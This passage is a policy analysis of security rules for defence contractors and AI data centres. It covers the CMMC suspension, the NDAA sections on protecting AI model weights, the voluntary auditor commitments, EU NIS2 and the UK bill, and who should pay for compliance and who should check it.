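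*Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk Despite CMMC Phase II*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists several similar cases. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 when a consultant had put it at minus 142, and paid $4.6 million. The government recovered more than $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 financial year. Holland & Knight (2026) argues that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk, because they lose the outside record that could have supported their claims.

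That risk is real for a company that somebody reports or the government happens to inspect, but lawsuits reach too few companies to serve as a check on everybody. There were nine settlements in a year, some of them with companies outside the defence industry, while the Pentagon expected tens of thousands of contractors to need an outside assessment. LOGZONE's score also stood for 28 months before anyone tested it. A foreign intelligence service could have copied everything in that time, and a fine would not have undone the theft.

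A buyer can improve on self-assessment without breaking the suspension, for instance by asking for evidence that the contractor meets the ten requirements that matter most to its facility. Writing those requirements into the contract also gives the buyer a remedy that doesn't depend on proving that the contractor lied. A government buyer should first check with its lawyers that the wording does not reintroduce a suspended CMMC assessment under another name.

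Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its questions about reform, and that more than half of respondents favoured the pause and some reform (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies wants to replace checks at a single moment with continuous ones, and pointed out that CMMC doesn't cover the resilience of factory equipment. Both criticisms are fair, and they apply equally to an AI data centre's servers and chillers. But continuous monitoring is still self-assessment if the contractor runs it and reports its own results, so somebody else has to check the sensors.

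Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create CMMC, argues against loosening the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026). The Cyber AB also defends outside assessment but supports cutting duplicate paperwork. It accredits the assessors, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. They include clearer marking of sensitive information, credit for work done under other standards, and perhaps a narrower restart of phase 2, according to *CMMC Pause* by the security company Hive Systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have approved any of these options or set a new date by early December.

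### What Congress ordered for military AI

The suspension also disrupts a plan for AI security that Congress based partly on CMMC. Two sections of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with that plan.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to put in place a security policy for all its AI, covering threats such as altered or stolen models and malicious code hidden in model files. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon also had to review how well its existing practices work and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)).

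U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the closest thing in American law to a security mandate for AI data centres. It covers anyone with a Pentagon contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system that the department has acquired. It protects the system's components, including model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build it. The Pentagon must write a framework of physical and cyber security practices, then make contractors follow it through changes to its contract rules or similar action. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems.

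The definition of a covered system excludes a developer's unreleased model if the Pentagon has not acquired it, even though that may be the model a foreign state most wants. It also excludes the forty-hospital service entirely.

Before imposing a requirement, the Pentagon must weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefit. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and causes a two-month delay to a model worth $10 million a month. The total cost is $30 million. If the measure cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 4%, it pays for itself when a theft would do more than $500 million of harm. The result depends on the estimates of harm and of the change in risk, and nobody has good figures for either. An official who wants speed can choose numbers that favour it, so the department should publish its assumptions where secrecy allows, especially as the section calls for a transparent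 comparison of competing requirements.

There is reason to expect a tilt in that direction. In *The NDAA*, legal researchers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast the section with a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that included the phrase "speed wins". They expect that Congress may have to be persistent to get a rigorous analysis.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to build the framework onto existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the framework, and that CMMC took years to come into effect after Congress called for it in the 2020 act. The Pentagon can still write the AI requirements while CMMC is suspended. But if it attaches them to CMMC as it now stands, a company hosting a frontier model for the military would assess its own compliance.

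An update on section 1513 was due on 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published that update or the August report on section 1512. The act requires it to send both to congressional committees but does not require it to publish them, so it may have met the deadlines. Without the published documents, companies designing facilities now do not know what requirements they may later have to meet.

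The 2027 act may add to this, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on 15 June (U.S. Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). That version would offer contractors grants of up to $100,000 towards outside certification at CMMC level 2, according to National Law Review. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI systems.

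The most useful proposal on this subject is in a separate U.S. Senate bill, which would apply to companies that supply frontier models to the department. It would count the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap in California's law for these suppliers.

### Voluntary auditors and essential services

The White House has taken a lighter approach with the largest AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September.

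The auditors will therefore start work a month before anyone has to specify what they are auditing against. This need not matter much if they spend the month learning how the companies work. It matters more whether they are allowed to enter the data centres, test the egress limits and publish a bad result. A government that buys a model from one of these companies could make access to the audit report a condition of the contract, which would give the voluntary promise some force.

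Under the EU's NIS2 directive, large cloud and data centre companies are normally "essential entities". National authorities can inspect and audit them even when there are no signs of a violation. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Medium-sized companies are usually "important entities", which face checks only when there are signs of a violation and have lower maximum fines. The directive also requires managers to approve the security measures.

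NIS2 may not cover an AI developer's private training cluster, because a company that runs a data centre purely for its own use is not providing a data centre service. The developer is still covered if it qualifies in another way, for example by selling cloud services. The hospital service cannot rely on this exclusion, because it sells computing to others and its customers are often covered themselves.

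Britain named data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave them more government help in an emergency but no new security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add duties for data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself. At 130 kilowatts a rack, eight racks of accelerators would reach the lower threshold and 77 the higher one. The bill would therefore cover large private training clusters, which NIS2 does not. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centres, and the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many details depend on later regulations.

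Both laws require measures in proportion to the risk. Neither specifies a level of attacker, so an inspector from either regulator could find a site compliant even though an OC4 operation would breach it. Both laws give inspectors the right to enter a site and ask questions, which American law mostly does not do for private AI data centres. The buyer or the regulator still has to supply the threat model and the numbers.

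### Who pays, and who checks

Opponents of binding rules make two main arguments. The first is that rules slow down a technology in which the United States and China are competing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, explicitly rejects the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The second is that rules favour large companies, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. A $102,000 assessment costs a company with annual sales of $1 million about 10% of its revenue, and one with sales of $1 billion about 0.01%. CSIS adds that a newcomer may have to pay for the assessment before winning any work, while established contractors already have compliant networks.

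The case for binding rules is that the theft of a model can harm the public far more than its developer. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million in sales and the public $2 billion in damage to national security. A $30 million measure that cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points would be worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to the developer and the public combined. Even a careful, honest company would reject the measure if it considered only its own finances, which is why voluntary standards tend to stop at the level that protects the company. CSIS makes a related point that the theft of weapons data from a supplier is no less damaging because the supplier is small.

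The argument about small firms is much weaker for the data centres themselves. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each provides about $263 million of computing a year, so an assessment costing $1 million would add about 0.4%. Delay can cost far more, because a finished cluster that waits a month for approval wastes about $22 million of computing. Assessors should therefore work alongside the builders and test each hall as it is completed. Where the facility depends on small suppliers, the operator can keep sensitive plans on its own system and let the suppliers view only what they need, so that they have much less to protect.

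Governments have four broad ways to get these measures adopted.

| Method | Who pays | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Bidders at first, then taxpayers through the price | The buyer, or an assessor it accepts | Reaches only companies that want the contract |
| Licensing | Operators, then their customers | A regulator, before the site opens | Slow, and the regulator needs engineers who are hard to hire |
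| Liability | The operator, if a case succeeds; otherwise the victims | Courts, investigators and whistleblowers | Comes after the damage, and stolen weights are hard to trace |
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | The body that awards the money | May pay for work that companies owed or would have done anyway |

Enforcement through procurement best suits defence and intelligence facilities, because the government can refuse to put its data in a building that doesn't meet the requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that such requirements also give vendors a commercial reason to design security in from the start. That is plausible where a company uses the same buildings for military and commercial customers, but a company could instead build one hardened hall for the Pentagon and leave the rest unchanged.

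Subsidies make the most sense for things no single buyer would pay for, such as accelerators with better tamper protection or the training of more assessors. The Senate's proposed grants are less well targeted. A $100,000 grant would nearly cover the Pentagon's estimated cost of a level 2 assessment, but if the suspension continues, contracting officers will not be allowed to require the resulting certificate.

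The requirements are hardest to enforce against a private developer with no government contract. It may hold weights that a hostile state would spend hundreds of millions of dollars to steal, yet neither section 1513 nor the False Claims Act applies to it. Ordinary lawsuits are a poor substitute because the public would struggle to prove that a given theft harmed any particular person. The most direct solution would be some form of licensing, limited to sites that hold the few most capable models, but this would need assessors who can judge an SL4 or SL5 design, and there are very few of them. A government could first require developers to admit inspectors and report stolen weights, then introduce licensing once it has people able to decide who should get a licence.

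The forty-hospital group can do something similar without a new law. Each hospital has little influence over a large supplier and probably no one who can test an accelerator cluster, but together they could appoint one assessor and split the cost. If the assessor charged $400,000 a year, each hospital would pay $10,000. The contract could also hold back 10% of the supplier's fee each quarter until the assessor has restored the service at the second site and has tried and failed to open one hospital's record while logged in at another.
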